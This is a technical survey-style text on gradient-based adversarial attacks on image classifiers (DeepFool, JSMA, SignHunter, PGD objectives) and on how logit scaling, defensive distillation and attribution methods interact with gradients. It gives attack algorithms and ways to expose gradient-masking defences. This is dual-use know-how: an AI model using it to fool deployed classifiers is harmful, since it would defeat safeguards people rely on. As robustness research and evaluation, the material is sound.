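Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues begin with a linear classifier for two classes, $f(x) = w \cdot x + b$, which assigns the label by the sign of $f$. The boundary between the classes is the set of images where $f(x) = 0$. The shortest route there runs parallel to $w$ and has length $|f(x)| / \|w\|$, so the change is

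$$r = -\frac{f(x)}{\|w\|^2}\, w$$

For a neural network, DeepFool replaces $w$ with the gradient of $f$ at the current image, takes the step, and repeats until the label changes. These steps tend to end exactly on the boundary, so DeepFool lengthens the final perturbation by 2% to cross it.

With more than two classes there are several boundaries to choose from. Let $c$ be the current label, $k$ another class, and $w_k$ the gradient of $z_k - z_c$, the difference between their logits. If the classifier were linear, the distance to the boundary with class $k$ would be

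$$d_k = \frac{z_c - z_k}{\|w_k\|}$$

DeepFool computes this distance for every other class and moves the input by the smallest one, in the direction of the corresponding $w_k$. The cat picture has logits of 4 for cat, 2 for dog and 1 for fox. If the gradient of the logit difference has length 4 for dog and 10 for fox, the estimated distances are (4 − 2)/4 = 0.5 to dog and (4 − 1)/10 = 0.3 to fox. DeepFool therefore moves the picture toward fox, even though the classifier gives dog a higher probability.

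Each pixel moves in proportion to its derivative, and the length of the gradient sets the length of the step. If every derivative were ten times larger and the logits stayed the same, DeepFool would go a tenth as far, while the fast gradient sign method would make exactly the same change as before. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues also give a version for the largest pixel change:

$$r = \frac{z_c - z_k}{\|w_k\|_1}\, \mathrm{sign}(w_k)$$

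where $\|w_k\|_1$ is the sum of the absolute derivatives. This version moves all pixels equally, as the fast gradient sign method does, but works out the amount for each image from the gradient.

In the original experiments, DeepFool typically needed fewer than three steps, which suggests that the linear approximation was fairly good between these images and their nearest boundaries. For GoogLeNet, an ImageNet classifier, DeepFool's average perturbation was 0.19% as long as the image, compared with 4.7% for the fast gradient sign method. On smaller networks for MNIST and CIFAR-10, DeepFool's perturbations were about 3.5 to 5 times shorter than the sign method's. These comparisons favor DeepFool because the sign method is designed to limit the largest pixel change rather than the perturbation's length, and because the researchers gave it the smallest $\varepsilon$ that fooled the classifier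 on 90% of images, which is more than many of those images needed. When they measured the largest pixel change instead and used the matching version of DeepFool, its perturbations on the smaller networks were about 2 to 3 times smaller.

DeepFool is not guaranteed to find the shortest change, because at each step it moves toward the boundary that looks nearest. In practice, its perturbations were slightly shorter than those from the much slower optimisation method of Szegedy and colleagues. DeepFool took 0.8 seconds per image on GoogLeNet, ten times as long as the sign method.

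### Ranking pixels

The Jacobian-based saliency map attack (JSMA) is the attack that Papernot and colleagues built on their observation that large derivatives narrow the search. It changes as few pixels as possible and makes the classifier output a particular wrong label $t$. It therefore needs a score for each pixel. For the version that brightens pixels, the score combines two derivatives:

$$a_i = \frac{\partial z_t}{\partial x_i}, \qquad b_i = \sum_{j \neq t} \frac{\partial z_j}{\partial x_i}$$

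$$S_i = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } a_i < 0 \text{ or } b_i > 0 \\ a_i \, |b_i| & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

One derivative gives the rate at which brightening the pixel changes the target's logit, and the other gives the rate at which it changes the sum of all the other logits. The score is zero if brightening the pixel lowers the target's logit or raises that sum. A second map, for darkening pixels, reverses both conditions.

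Very few single pixels meet both conditions, so the attack scores pixels in pairs. Papernot and colleagues give an example. One pixel has a derivative of 5 for the target class, but its derivatives for the other classes add up to 0.1, when the sum should be negative. A second pixel has −0.5 for the target, which should be positive, and −6 for the others. Each pixel scores zero alone. Together they meet both conditions, with 4.5 for the target and −5.9 for the others, which gives a score of about 26.6.

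An attack on a digit image then goes as follows:

1. Compute the derivatives of all ten logits with respect to all 784 pixels.
2. Add up $a$ and $b$ for each pair of pixels still in the search, and choose the pair with the highest score.
3. Set both pixels to full intensity and remove them from the search.
4. Stop if the label is now $t$ or the attack has used up its allowance of pixels. Otherwise return to the first step.

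Papernot and colleagues tested this attack on 30,000 MNIST images, targeting each of the nine wrong labels for every image, for a total of 270,000 attempts. The attack could change up to 14.5% of the pixels, and it succeeded in 97.10% of attempts. Successful attempts changed 4.02% of the pixels on average, or about 32 of 784. Including failures, the average was 4.44%. The altered pixels are visible as bright specks, but participants in an online study still named the digit correctly 90% of the time when up to about 14% of the pixels were changed, compared with 95.3% for unaltered images. When more pixels were changed, they were correct 71% of the time.

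Checking the pairs takes a lot of computation. A digit image has 306,936 of them, and a colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels has about 11 billion. Papernot and colleagues needed less than a second per digit, but the survey *Adversarial Examples* (2017) calls the method very slow because of the computation it requires.

The score multiplies two rates of change, so it also isn't a first-order prediction of any one output. A pixel with $a$ = 10 and $b$ = −0.1 scores 1, while a pixel with $a$ = 2 and $b$ = −2 scores 4, although the first raises the target's logit five times as fast. And $b$ counts every other class equally, including those with no chance of becoming the label. *Probabilistic Jacobian-based Saliency Maps Attacks* (Combey, Loison and colleagues, 2020) corrected this unweighted counting by weighting each class's derivative by its current probability. If the classifier gives three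 classes probabilities of 0.5, 0.49 and 0.01 and the attacker wants the second, the weighted score depends almost entirely on how the pixel affects the first class and the target.

### Pixels near black or white

A large derivative is useless if the pixel can't move in the direction that helps, as when a white pixel would have to get brighter. If an attacker may change only a few pixels, but by any amount, the right first-order score for a pixel is its derivative times the room left in the useful direction:

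$$s_i = \begin{cases} g_i \, (1 - x_i) & \text{if } g_i > 0 \\ |g_i| \, x_i & \text{if } g_i < 0 \end{cases}$$

This is simply the predicted rise in the loss from pushing the pixel to its limit. With four pixels, the correction can turn the ranking upside down:

| Pixel value | Derivative | Useful direction | Room | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.98 | 5 | brighter | 0.02 | 0.10 |
| 0.05 | −4 | darker | 0.05 | 0.20 |
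| 0.40 | 1 | brighter | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| 0.90 | −0.8 | darker | 0.90 | 0.72 |

If the budget also limits each pixel's change to $\varepsilon$, a pixel's room is the smaller of $\varepsilon$ and its distance to the end of the range. When $\varepsilon$ is eight gray levels, the correction affects only pixels within eight levels of black or white. The four scores become 0.10, 0.125, 0.031 and 0.025, and their order is much closer to that of the raw derivatives. The correction therefore matters most for attacks that change a few pixels a lot, and for images such as MNIST digits, where most pixels are close to one end of the range.

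When brightening pixels, Combey and colleagues' Taylor JSMA accounts for how much brighter each pixel can get by multiplying both derivatives in the saliency score by $1 - x_i$. In their targeted attacks it did better than weighting by probability alone, so accounting for this room helped. Both versions were faster and more efficient than the original JSMA on MNIST and CIFAR-10. Carlini and Wagner's attack designed to change few pixels was more efficient still, but on CIFAR-10 it took more than 50 times as long.

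When Papernot and colleagues darkened pixels instead of brightening them, the success rate was only 64.7%. They attributed this to the network having less information to misread once ink is removed. A lack of room may also have contributed, because most of a digit image is black background that can't get any darker, which left the attack far fewer useful pixels to choose from. The algorithm as printed removes a black pixel from the search only after choosing it, so it could waste moves. *Maximal Jacobian-based Saliency Map Attack* (2018) introduced a version that can both raise and lower pixel values.

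How an attack should account for the valid pixel range, 0 to 1, depends on what its budget limits. The fast gradient sign method limits the change to each pixel separately, so clipping the result to this range still gives the best first-order change. The CleverHans library offers this clipping as an option. When the budget limits the total change instead, the best first-order change without a range puts the whole budget on the pixel with the largest derivative. *Mind the box* (2021) uses a total budget of 12, but no pixel value can move by more than 1, so an attack that uses the whole budget must change at least 12 values. The best first-order change then moves the pixel with the largest derivative to its limit, then the pixel with the next largest, and so on until the budget runs out. The raw derivative gives the correct order here because every unit of change uses the same amount of the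 budget. When the budget limits the number of pixels changed, each pixel uses the same amount however far it moves, so the order must also depend on how far each pixel can move within the range.

### How much of the effect comes from the largest derivatives

If most of an attack's effect came from a small group of high-gradient pixels, an attacker who got only those signs right should do nearly as well as one who knew them all. Ilyas and colleagues tested this on 1,000 ImageNet images with a single sign step and $\varepsilon$ = 0.05, or about 13 gray levels. They set a certain percentage of the signs correctly and chose the rest at random. In one version, the correct signs went to the pixel values with the largest derivatives, and in the other they went to randomly selected pixel values.

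Using the gradient's correct sign for a random 20% of the input values was enough to make the classifier mislabel more than 60% of the images. Al-Dujaili and O'Reilly (2019), in *There are No Bit Parts for Sign Bits in Black-Box Attacks*, repeated the test on ImageNet and extended it to MNIST and CIFAR-10. Using the correct sign for the 30% of input values with the largest derivatives made each of the three networks mislabel about 70% of the images.

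To first order, using the correct signs for a random 20% of pixels and random signs for the rest gives 20% of the full predicted rise in the loss, because the random signs contribute nothing on average. The largest derivatives contribute more than their share, by an amount that depends on how uneven the gradient is. If the derivatives vary like draws from a normal distribution with mean zero, the top 20% by size account for 44% of the predicted rise and the top 30% for 58%. An attacker with limited knowledge would therefore do well to start with the largest derivatives, but the other pixels would still account for much of the effect.

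Changes with only 20% of the predicted rise fool the classifier so often more because of the size of the budget than because of which pixels change. That 20% equals the predicted rise from a full sign step with $\varepsilon$ = 0.01, or 2.6 gray levels, and ordinary ImageNet classifiers are vulnerable to changes of about that size. The percentages may also include images that the classifier would have mislabelled anyway.

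Al-Dujaili and O'Reilly found that the partial signs worked much less well on MNIST and CIFAR-10 under a Euclidean budget. Part of the reason may be that this budget was tighter. A change of Euclidean length 3, spread equally over the 784 pixels of a digit, moves each pixel by 0.11, compared with 0.3 in the main test. On CIFAR-10, the figures are 2.3 and 12 gray levels. Moving every pixel equally is also not the best way to use a Euclidean budget.

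Gradients appear to be spread fairly evenly across an image's pixels. Al-Dujaili and O'Reilly plotted the absolute derivatives for 1,000 images from each dataset and found that, with some exceptions, the values for each image lay within a narrow range. Ilyas and colleagues also saw no sign that loss gradients are sparse, meaning close to zero at all but a few pixels.

Al-Dujaili and O'Reilly's SignHunter can only query the model for its loss, and it never measures the size of a derivative. It starts with a random sign for every pixel value and flips all the signs, then half of them at a time, then a quarter and so on, keeping each flip that raises the loss. On an ImageNet classifier with 268,203 input values, it fooled the model on 98% of images and needed 579 queries on average when it succeeded. By then its smallest flips covered about 500 values at once, so it cannot have worked out most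 of the signs individually, and a rough match with the gradient's signs across the whole image was enough. Under the Euclidean budget, its failure rate on ImageNet rose from 2% to 23%.

All these tests change every pixel, including those with random signs, so they measure which signs an attacker needs to know, but not how well an attack would do if it left the low-gradient pixels alone. JSMA does leave them alone, and its results show how well an attack can do by changing only a few pixels. Changing 32 pixels by at most the full range gives a total change of no more than 32, while a sign step of 0.25 on all 784 pixels of a digit adds up to as much as 196. The Euclidean lengths are closer, at no more than 5.7 and 7. The comparison is rough because the networks and goals differed, and Papernot and colleagues did not report a control with randomly chosen pixels. JSMA also ranks the pixels again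 after changing each pair, so the first gradient might not have picked out all 32.

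## Which output to differentiate, and how to compare gradients between images

A classifier has many outputs, and each has its own input gradient. The fast gradient sign method differentiates the loss, DeepFool the differences between logits, and JSMA the logits themselves. The choice often matters little for attacks that use only the gradient's signs, but it matters a great deal when comparing the sizes of gradients, because the loss gradient can be tiny even at an image very close to a decision boundary.

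### Why the loss gradient shrinks with confidence

The cross-entropy loss is $-z_y + \log \sum_j \exp(z_j)$, where $y$ is the correct class. Differentiating the logarithm gives a sum of all the logit gradients, each weighted by the probability of its class, so

$$\nabla \mathcal{L} = -\nabla z_y + \sum_j p_j \nabla z_j = \sum_c (p_c - t_c)\, \nabla z_c$$

where $t_c$ is 1 for the correct class and 0 for every other class. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, use this formula to explain why attacks on very confident classifiers can fail. Each weight is the error in one class's probability. For the cat picture with logits of 4, 2 and 1, the weights are −0.156 for cat, 0.114 for dog and 0.042 for fox. If the probability of cat rises to 0.9999, no weight is larger than 0.0001 in size, and the loss gradient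 nearly vanishes unless the logits are extremely steep.

With two classes, the formula depends only on the margin $m$:

$$\nabla \mathcal{L} = -\frac{\nabla m}{1 + e^m}$$

Once the margin exceeds about 3, each additional unit of margin reduces the loss gradient by a factor of about 2.7, even if the gradient of the margin itself stays the same.

The gradient of the correct class's probability is $-p_y \nabla \mathcal{L}$. It shrinks in the same way when the classifier is confident and correct, and it also vanishes when the classifier is confidently wrong, because $p_y$ is then close to 0. The loss gradient stays large in that case, which helps an attacker who wants a particular wrong label $t$. The attacker can compute the loss as if $t$ were correct and then lower it. When the classifier is confident in $y$, the gradient of that loss is close to $\nabla z_y - \nabla z_t$, with no small factor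 shrinking it. Code can still lose this gradient if it rounds the probability of $t$ to zero before taking the logarithm.

A single logit's gradient does not shrink with confidence, but it leaves out the other classes. Suppose brightening a pixel raises the cat logit at a rate of 3 and the dog logit at a rate of 4. The cat logit's derivative is positive, but brightening the pixel makes dog more probable relative to cat. Adam, Smirnov and colleagues ran into this problem in *Reducing Adversarial Example Transferability Using Gradient Regularization* (2019), when they trained pairs of networks to have gradients in different directions so that an attack on one would not work on the other. They used probabilities instead of logits because a change that left the correct class's logit alone could still raise another class's logit.

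### Comparing two images

In a two-class problem, if image A has a margin of 10 and a margin gradient of Euclidean length 100, its loss gradient has length 100/(1 + e¹⁰) ≈ 0.0045. If image B has a margin of 1 and a margin gradient of length 5, its loss gradient has length 5/(1 + e) ≈ 1.34, about 300 times as long as A's.

Moving A against its margin gradient lowers the margin by 100 per unit of distance, so the margin should reach zero after a distance of 0.1. For B the distance is 1/5 = 0.2. A is therefore closer to the boundary, although B looks far more fragile when the two are ranked by loss gradient. A's loss gradient is small only because the classifier is confident.

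The loss gradient also predicts the loss badly at A, even if the margin falls linearly. Over a distance of 0.1, it predicts a rise of 0.00045, but the loss rises by 0.69, about 1,500 times as much. At B, it predicts a rise of 0.27 over a distance of 0.2, and the loss rises by 0.38. The curvature that causes these errors comes entirely from the softmax and the logarithm, since the logits in the example are linear.

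The number to compare between images is therefore the margin divided by the length of its gradient:

$$d = \frac{m}{\|\nabla m\|}$$

DeepFool computes this distance before its first step. When there are more than two classes, it takes the smallest distance over all the wrong labels. When the budget limits the largest pixel change, the divisor is the sum of the absolute derivatives.

Melamed, Yehudai and Shamir (2024), in *MALT Powers Up Adversarial Attacks*, prove that the smallest of these distances is exact for a linear classifier. It is also exact for a neural network if every difference between the correct logit and another logit changes linearly out to that distance in all directions. In a ReLU network, this holds if no ReLU switches on or off within that distance. In both cases, the step must also keep every pixel value between 0 and 1. Otherwise the distance is only an estimate and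 can be too high or too low.

Melamed and colleagues estimate the distance to a wrong label by dividing the difference between two logits by the length of that difference's gradient. Their attack, MALT, computes this ratio for the top 100 labels and attacks the nine with the smallest estimated distance. AutoAttack, a combination of four attacks that Croce and Hein assembled, aims its targeted attacks at the nine wrong labels with the highest logits. In two ImageNet examples where AutoAttack failed, MALT succeeded with labels whose logits ranked only 18th and 52nd. On robust CIFAR-100 and ImageNet models, MALT fooled the classifier on every image that AutoAttack did and on some others, with about 1,900 forward and backward passes per image instead of about 9,700. These results compare different labels for one image rather than different images, but they are good evidence that logits alone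 are a poor guide to distance.

The loss gradient carries some information about distance to the boundary. Li, Wang and Wu (2020), in *Are L2 adversarial examples intrinsically different?*, measured its Euclidean length on MNIST and CIFAR-10, taking the predicted label as correct. It was tiny for unaltered images and much larger for adversarial examples from attacks that minimise the Euclidean length of the change. Such attacks stop just past the boundary, where the classifier is unsure. Attacks that limit the largest pixel change often push the image well beyond the boundary, and Li and colleagues found no clear separation between those images and unaltered ones. A large loss gradient is thus mainly a sign of low confidence. It ranks images by distance only if their margin gradients are about equally long, and those of A and B are not.

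### Multiplying every logit by a constant

If someone multiplies all of a classifier's logits by the same positive constant, the order of the logits stays the same, and so does the label of every possible image. The new classifier is exactly as easy to fool as the old one. Its gradients are different, however. Dividing the logits by 10 has this effect on A and B:

| | A | B | A, logits divided by 10 | B, logits divided by 10 |
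|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length of probability gradient | 0.0045 | 0.98 | 1.97 | 0.12 |
| Length of loss gradient | 0.0045 | 1.34 | 2.69 | 0.24 |
| Length of margin gradient | 100 | 5 | 10 | 0.5 |
| Estimated distance | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.2 |

The logit and margin gradients become a tenth as long. The loss gradient grows at A and shrinks at B, and A's is now 11 times as long as B's. Any ranking of images by their loss gradients therefore depends on a scale that doesn't affect the labels. The estimated distance stays the same because the margin and its gradient change by the same factor.

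Rescaling the logits can weaken a sign attack, even though the attack ignores the size of each derivative. With two classes, rescaling changes no signs in the loss gradient. With more classes, some signs can change, because the runner-up dominates the weighted sum that forms the gradient when the scale is large, and the other classes count more equally when it is small. A more serious problem occurs when derivatives are too small for the computer to represent. The smallest positive 32-bit floating-point number is about 10⁻⁴⁵. A smaller derivative becomes exactly zero, so its sign is also zero and the attack leaves that pixel unchanged.

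Croce and Hein showed this on a published CIFAR-10 model. They ran 100 steps of PGD with a budget of eight gray levels, after dividing the logits by 1, 10, 100 or 1,000. Without rescaling, almost every derivative was zero, so PGD was ineffective and the model looked robust. Rescaling alone gave a much lower and more accurate estimate of robust accuracy.

The negative margin avoids the vanishing gradients that softmax causes, though extreme rescaling of the logits could in principle still cause numerical trouble. Croce and Hein therefore proposed the difference of logits ratio (DLR), which divides the negative margin by the gap between the highest and third-highest logits. For the cat picture, DLR is −(4 − 2)/(4 − 1) = −0.67, and multiplying the logits by 100 doesn't change it. They ran the same improved version of PGD with each objective on 43 models trained to resist changes of limited size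 at each pixel. The average robust accuracy was 54.0% with cross-entropy, 49.5% with the negative margin and 48.5% with DLR. The images and models were the same, so about five percentage points of apparent robustness came from the choice of output. For models trained to resist changes of limited Euclidean length, the choice made little difference.

Later defences had the same problem. *Evaluating the Robustness of Geometry-Aware Instance-Reweighted Adversarial Training* (2021) found that a method which gives some training images more weight in the loss had produced subtle gradient masking, which an attack exposed by rescaling the logits.

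### Adding the same function to every logit

Softmax depends only on the differences between logits, so adding the same number to all of them leaves every probability unchanged. The number may even vary from image to image. Srinivas and Fleuret (2020), in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, point out what this does to logit gradients. If $g(x)$ is any differentiable function of the image and every logit $z_c$ becomes $z_c + g(x)$, then

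$$\nabla z_c \;\to\; \nabla z_c + \nabla g$$

Since $g$ is arbitrary, the logit gradient can be made into anything. For instance, let $g$ be 1,000 times the value of the top-left pixel. Every logit's saliency map then has a very bright spot in that corner, although the pixel has no more influence on the probabilities than before. The loss gradient does not change, because its weights on the logit gradients add up to zero and $\nabla g$ cancels. $\nabla g$ also cancels in the margin gradient, so adding $g$ does not change the distance estimate, and neither does a change of scale.

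Lerma and Lucas (2023), in *A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores*, made such a change to VGG19, a convolutional network trained on ImageNet. They increased every logit by ten times the sum of the activations at the top-left position of the network's final pooling layer. They used Grad-CAM, which makes a heatmap from derivatives with respect to the last convolutional layer instead of the pixels, but the same algebra applies. After the change, heatmaps computed from logits highlighted the top-left corner whether the picture showed a football, a maze or a dog, while heatmaps computed from probabilities stayed the same. Further training would not remove the addition, because the loss does not depend on it.

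Nobody adds such a function to an ordinary network on purpose, and ordinary logit maps do roughly pick out objects. To explain why, Srinivas and Fleuret interpreted a logit as an unscaled estimate of how likely an image is among all images of the logit's class. They suggested that logit gradients look sensible when this estimate happens to match the real distribution of images. To test the idea, they trained some CIFAR-100 networks with a term that improved the match and others with a term that worsened it. They then replaced the pixels with the smallest derivatives by the image's average value and measured how much accuracy remained. Networks with a better match kept the most accuracy, along with networks trained with a gradient penalty. Their gradients also identified the unimportant pixels of an ordinary network better than that network's own gradients did.

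Srinivas and Fleuret concluded that logit maps reflect the hidden model of what images look like more than how the classifier separates classes, and advised against using them as explanations. However, *A Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attributions* (2024) found that gradient-based methods located the relevant region better with logits, although their results varied a lot with the choice of output, and that it is often unclear which output published methods explain. *Pre or Post-Softmax Scores in Gradient-based Attribution Methods, What is Best?* (2023), also by Lerma and Lucas, generally favours probabilities but makes an exception for methods such as Grad-CAM that suffer from vanishing gradients.

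*CAMs as Shapley Value-based Explainers* (2025) describes the choice as still under debate and explains one advantage of probabilities. Before the step that removes negative values, the Grad-CAM heatmap for the probability of class $c$ is

$$E_c^{\text{post}} = p_c \sum_{k \neq c} p_k \,(E_c - E_k)$$

where $E_c$ and $E_k$ are the heatmaps for the logits. Subtracting $E_k$ removes regions that support another class just as much. The factors $p_c$ and $p_k$ are also why this heatmap fades when the classifier is confident. The gradient of a difference between two logits keeps the subtraction without the fading, so it is a better choice for asking why a classifier prefers one particular class to another.

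No choice of output makes gradients fully reliable. Srinivas and Fleuret also showed that adding a tiny, rapid oscillation to the loss can change its gradient enormously while barely changing the loss.

### Defensive distillation

The best-known case of a misleading loss gradient is a defence that Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2015) proposed in *Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks*. Distillation trains one network to reproduce the probabilities of another. Defensive distillation uses two networks of the same design and a softmax with a temperature $T$, which divides every logit by $T$ before computing the probabilities:

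1. Train a network with a high temperature, such as 100.
2. Record the probabilities it gives for each training image.
3. Train the second network to reproduce those probabilities at the same temperature.
4. Set the temperature back to 1 when using the second network.

Papernot and colleagues wanted to make the classifier smoother. They showed that, for fixed logits, a higher temperature shrinks the derivatives of the probabilities, and they expected the trained weights to preserve this low sensitivity after the temperature returned to 1.

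The researchers attacked each network 900 times with JSMA, allowing it to change up to 112 pixel values. They reported that distillation at a temperature of 100 cut the attack's success rate from 95.89% to 0.45% on MNIST and from 87.89% to 5.11% on CIFAR-10. Accuracy on unaltered images changed by less than 1.4 percentage points. The average size of the derivatives was below 10⁻⁴⁰ for 7,908 of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images in the distilled network, compared with 8 in the ordinary network. Papernot and McDaniel reported in *On the Effectiveness of Defensive Distillation* (July 2016) that the defence also worked against the fast gradient sign method.

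That same month, Carlini and Wagner (2016) argued in *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples* that the tiny gradients came from the scale of the logits. At a temperature of 100, logits of 4, 2 and 1 give almost equal probabilities, so the network has to produce logits of about 400, 200 and 100 to be confident during training. When the temperature is set back to 1, the top two logits differ by 200, so the second class has a probability of about 10⁻⁸⁷, which a 32-bit number rounds to zero. In their measurements, the absolute values of the logits added up to 5.8 on average for an ordinary network and 482 for a distilled one.

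Carlini and Wagner divided the logits by 100 before the softmax, which restored the gradients, and simplified how JSMA scores pixels. Against a distilled network, the modified attack produced the chosen wrong label on 96.4% of digits and changed 36 pixels on average. Against an ordinary network, it succeeded 86% of the time and changed 45 pixels. They cautioned that this comparison was not entirely fair, because they had tuned the modifications to the attack for distilled networks.

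In their longer paper, Carlini and Wagner changed the objective instead. They compared seven objectives on ordinary networks, using the same optimiser. In one version of the test on MNIST, attacks using three objectives based directly on probabilities reached a randomly chosen wrong label in 44% to 55% of attempts. Attacks that minimised the difference between the highest other logit and the target label's logit succeeded every time. The target's logit rose almost linearly between the original image and the adversarial example, so its probability followed an S-shaped curve that was nearly flat near the original image.

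Attacks using this logit difference succeeded on every image they tried on distilled networks as well. The average changes needed to reach a random wrong label were:

| Measure of change | MNIST, ordinary | MNIST, distilled | CIFAR-10, ordinary | CIFAR-10, distilled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pixels changed | 16 | 19 | 13 | 15 |
| Euclidean length | 1.76 | 2.2 | 0.33 | 0.60 |
| Largest pixel change | 0.16 | 0.18 | 0.013 | 0.023 |

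Carlini and Wagner judged that distillation had added almost no value. That is a little harsh for CIFAR-10, where two of the three distances rose by about 80%, but the largest pixel change was still only six gray levels. The gain was far smaller than one would expect from gradients that were smaller by a factor of 10³⁰. Carlini and Wagner also found that a higher temperature did not make the network harder to fool.

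Distilled networks differ from ordinary ones in more than the scale of their logits. The original JSMA fails on them even when it uses logits, whose gradients do not vanish. Carlini and Wagner argued that the larger logits made JSMA's equal weighting of the other classes more harmful. But multiplying every logit by 100 leaves JSMA's ranking of pixels unchanged, so distillation must also have altered how the logits respond to the pixels. The fast gradient sign method also still failed with the logits divided by the temperature, and Carlini and Wagner could not explain why. *Extending Defensive Distillation* (2017) accepted that attackers could now evade the original defence and proposed a modified version.

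## How far from the image the prediction holds

The distance estimates behind DeepFool and MALT assume that the logits change at a constant rate up to a decision boundary. In a real network the gradient itself changes, and the faster it changes, the sooner a first-order prediction fails. This rate is called the curvature, and an upper limit on it guarantees a range within which the prediction holds. In trained networks, the gradient can mispredict how much the output will change even when the change to the image is smaller than the rounding error of an image file, although it often still correctly predicts whether the output will rise or fall for larger changes.

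### A guaranteed range

Take a smooth output $f$, such as the margin, and suppose that moving the image by any distance $s$ changes the gradient by at most $Ls$, with both measured as Euclidean lengths. The number $L$ is the limit on curvature. Now move the image a distance $t$ in a fixed direction $u$ of length 1. The slope starts at $g \cdot u$, and after a distance $s$ it differs from this by at most $Ls$. Adding up the differences along the path gives the largest possible error:

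$$\big|f(x+tu) - f(x) - t\,(g \cdot u)\big| \;\le\; \int_0^t L s \, ds \;=\; \frac{L t^2}{2}$$

The predicted change grows in proportion to the distance $t$, and the bound on its error grows with $t^2$. If the starting slope has size $a$, the error is at most a fraction $Lt/(2a)$ of the prediction. The predicted size is therefore accurate to within 10% up to a distance of $0.2a/L$, and the predicted sign is correct up to $2a/L$, ten times as far.

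The same bound shows when one pixel surely has more effect than another. Suppose an attacker can change either pixel $i$ or pixel $j$ by $t$, in whichever direction raises the output. Changing pixel $i$ raises it by at least $t|g_i| - Lt^2/2$, and changing pixel $j$ raises it by at most $t|g_j| + Lt^2/2$. Pixel $i$ is certain to win if the first amount exceeds the second, which simplifies to

$$|g_i| - |g_j| > Lt$$

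For a pixel with a derivative of 3 and a curvature limit of 50, the guarantees are:

| What is certain to be right | Condition | Limit on $t$ | In gray levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size of the effect, to within 10% | $t \le 0.2 \times 3/50$ | 0.012 | 3 |
| More effect than a pixel with derivative 1 | $t < (3-1)/50$ | 0.04 | 10 |
| Sign of the effect | $t < 2 \times 3/50$ | 0.12 | 31 |

The ranking rule can't be improved using $L$ alone. For example, if the output rises by $3t - 25t^2$ when the first pixel changes and by $t + 25t^2$ when the second does, both effects equal 0.08 at $t$ = 0.04, and beyond that the second pixel has more effect. When two derivatives are nearly equal, the guarantee covers only very small changes. If the second pixel's derivative were 2.9 instead of 1, the guarantee would end at half a gray level.

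$L$ is hard to find in practice. *Compositional Curvature Bounds for Deep Neural Networks* (2024) shows how to compute an upper limit on it layer by layer. If no layer can increase the distance between two inputs, the limit for the network is the sum of the layers' own curvature limits. But this limit has to hold for all possible images, including those where the curvature is greatest, so it may be far too high near a particular photograph.

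### Activation regions

The bound does not apply to a ReLU network, because no finite $L$ holds across the jumps in its gradient. These jumps occur between activation regions, which are sets of images that switch on the same neurons. Within a region, the layers combine into a single linear map plus a constant, so first-order predictions of the logits are exact.

Zhang and Wu (2020), in *Empirical Studies on the Properties of Linear Regions in Deep Neural Networks*, describe each region as a solid with flat faces, which they define by one inequality per neuron and two per pixel. Their digit classifier has three layers of 1,024 neurons, so a region is the set of images that satisfy 4,640 inequalities. The more neurons there are, the closer the nearest face is likely to be. Hanin and Rolnick (2019), in *Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep Networks*, give the distance to it as

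$$\min_{\text{neurons}} \frac{|z(x) - b|}{\|\nabla z(x)\|}$$

where $z(x)$ is a neuron's weighted sum and $b$ is the value at which it switches. DeepFool uses the same calculation for class boundaries. For fully connected networks trained on MNIST, Hanin and Rolnick found that the distance stayed between about 0.4 and 1.5 divided by the number of neurons. If that holds for a network with 3,072 neurons and pixel values from 0 to 1, the nearest face is at most 0.0005 away, or an eighth of a gray level in a single pixel.

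The classifier is thus exactly linear over only a very short distance, but the gradient can remain useful beyond the first boundary between linear regions. Johnson and Rim (2026), in *Adversarial Training Without Input Gradients via Low-Rank Householder Expansions*, show that when one neuron switches off, the table of derivatives loses a single term, the product of the neuron's gradient with respect to the pixels and its effect on each output. If 1,000 active neurons each contribute 0.003 to a slope of 3, switching off one leaves 2.997, while switching off 300 leaves 2.1. Zhang and Wu found that the gradients of neighbouring regions were closely related, so a prediction can stay accurate across many regions.

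Johnson and Rim trained digit classifiers using an expansion of the local linear map instead of input gradients. These classifiers were as robust to changes of up to 2% of the image's Euclidean length as classifiers trained with three PGD steps, but less robust to larger changes. Johnson and Rim suggest that this is because larger changes leave the activation region. But a typical digit has a length of about 9, so a 2% change has a length of about 0.18, which is hundreds of times the distance to the nearest face in the example above. Changes of that size probably already cross many faces, yet the local map is still informative for them.

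Second derivatives are equally unhelpful in a ReLU network, because those of the logits are zero at almost every image, even when the gradient changes sharply a short distance away. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues therefore estimate curvature by comparing gradients at two images a finite distance apart (*Robustness via curvature regularization, and vice versa*, 2018).

### Measurements on image encoders

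Szymkowiak, Bartkowiak and colleagues (2026), in *How Local Is Local Enough?*, measured the linear regime of image encoders. An encoder turns an image into an embedding, a vector of features, which many classifiers convert into logits with a final linear layer. The researchers used 1,000 ImageNet photographs and perturbations of 17 sizes, from 0.0066 to 66 gray levels (root-mean-square change per pixel value). For each image and size, they tried 2,048 random directions and compared the actual change in the embedding with the change predicted from its derivatives.

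The size ratio is the average squared length of the actual movement divided by that of the predicted movement, and the mean cosine measures how well the two movements agree in direction. The departure scale is the smallest perturbation at which either number falls outside a chosen tolerance. At a tolerance of 10%, this happens when the size ratio leaves the range from 0.9 to 1.11 or the mean cosine drops below 0.9. These limits correspond to an error of about 5% in length, since the size ratio uses squared lengths, or an angle of about 26 degrees between the movements.

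Szymkowiak and colleagues tested seven trained encoders, some convolutional and some transformers. The median departure scales, in gray levels, were:

| Encoder | Trained on | Random directions, 10% tolerance | Random directions, 50% tolerance | Most sensitive direction, 10% tolerance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | labelled images | 0.15 | 0.82 | 0.0066 or less |
| ConvNeXt-T | labelled images | 0.12 | 0.40 | 0.027 |
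| ViT-S/16 | labelled images | 0.16 | 0.70 | 0.0066 or less |
| DINOv2 | images alone | 0.31 | 1.23 | 0.035 |
| ConvNeXt-V2-T | images alone | 0.15 | 0.74 | about 0.01 |
| CLIP | images with text | 0.05 | 0.17 | 0.0066 or less |
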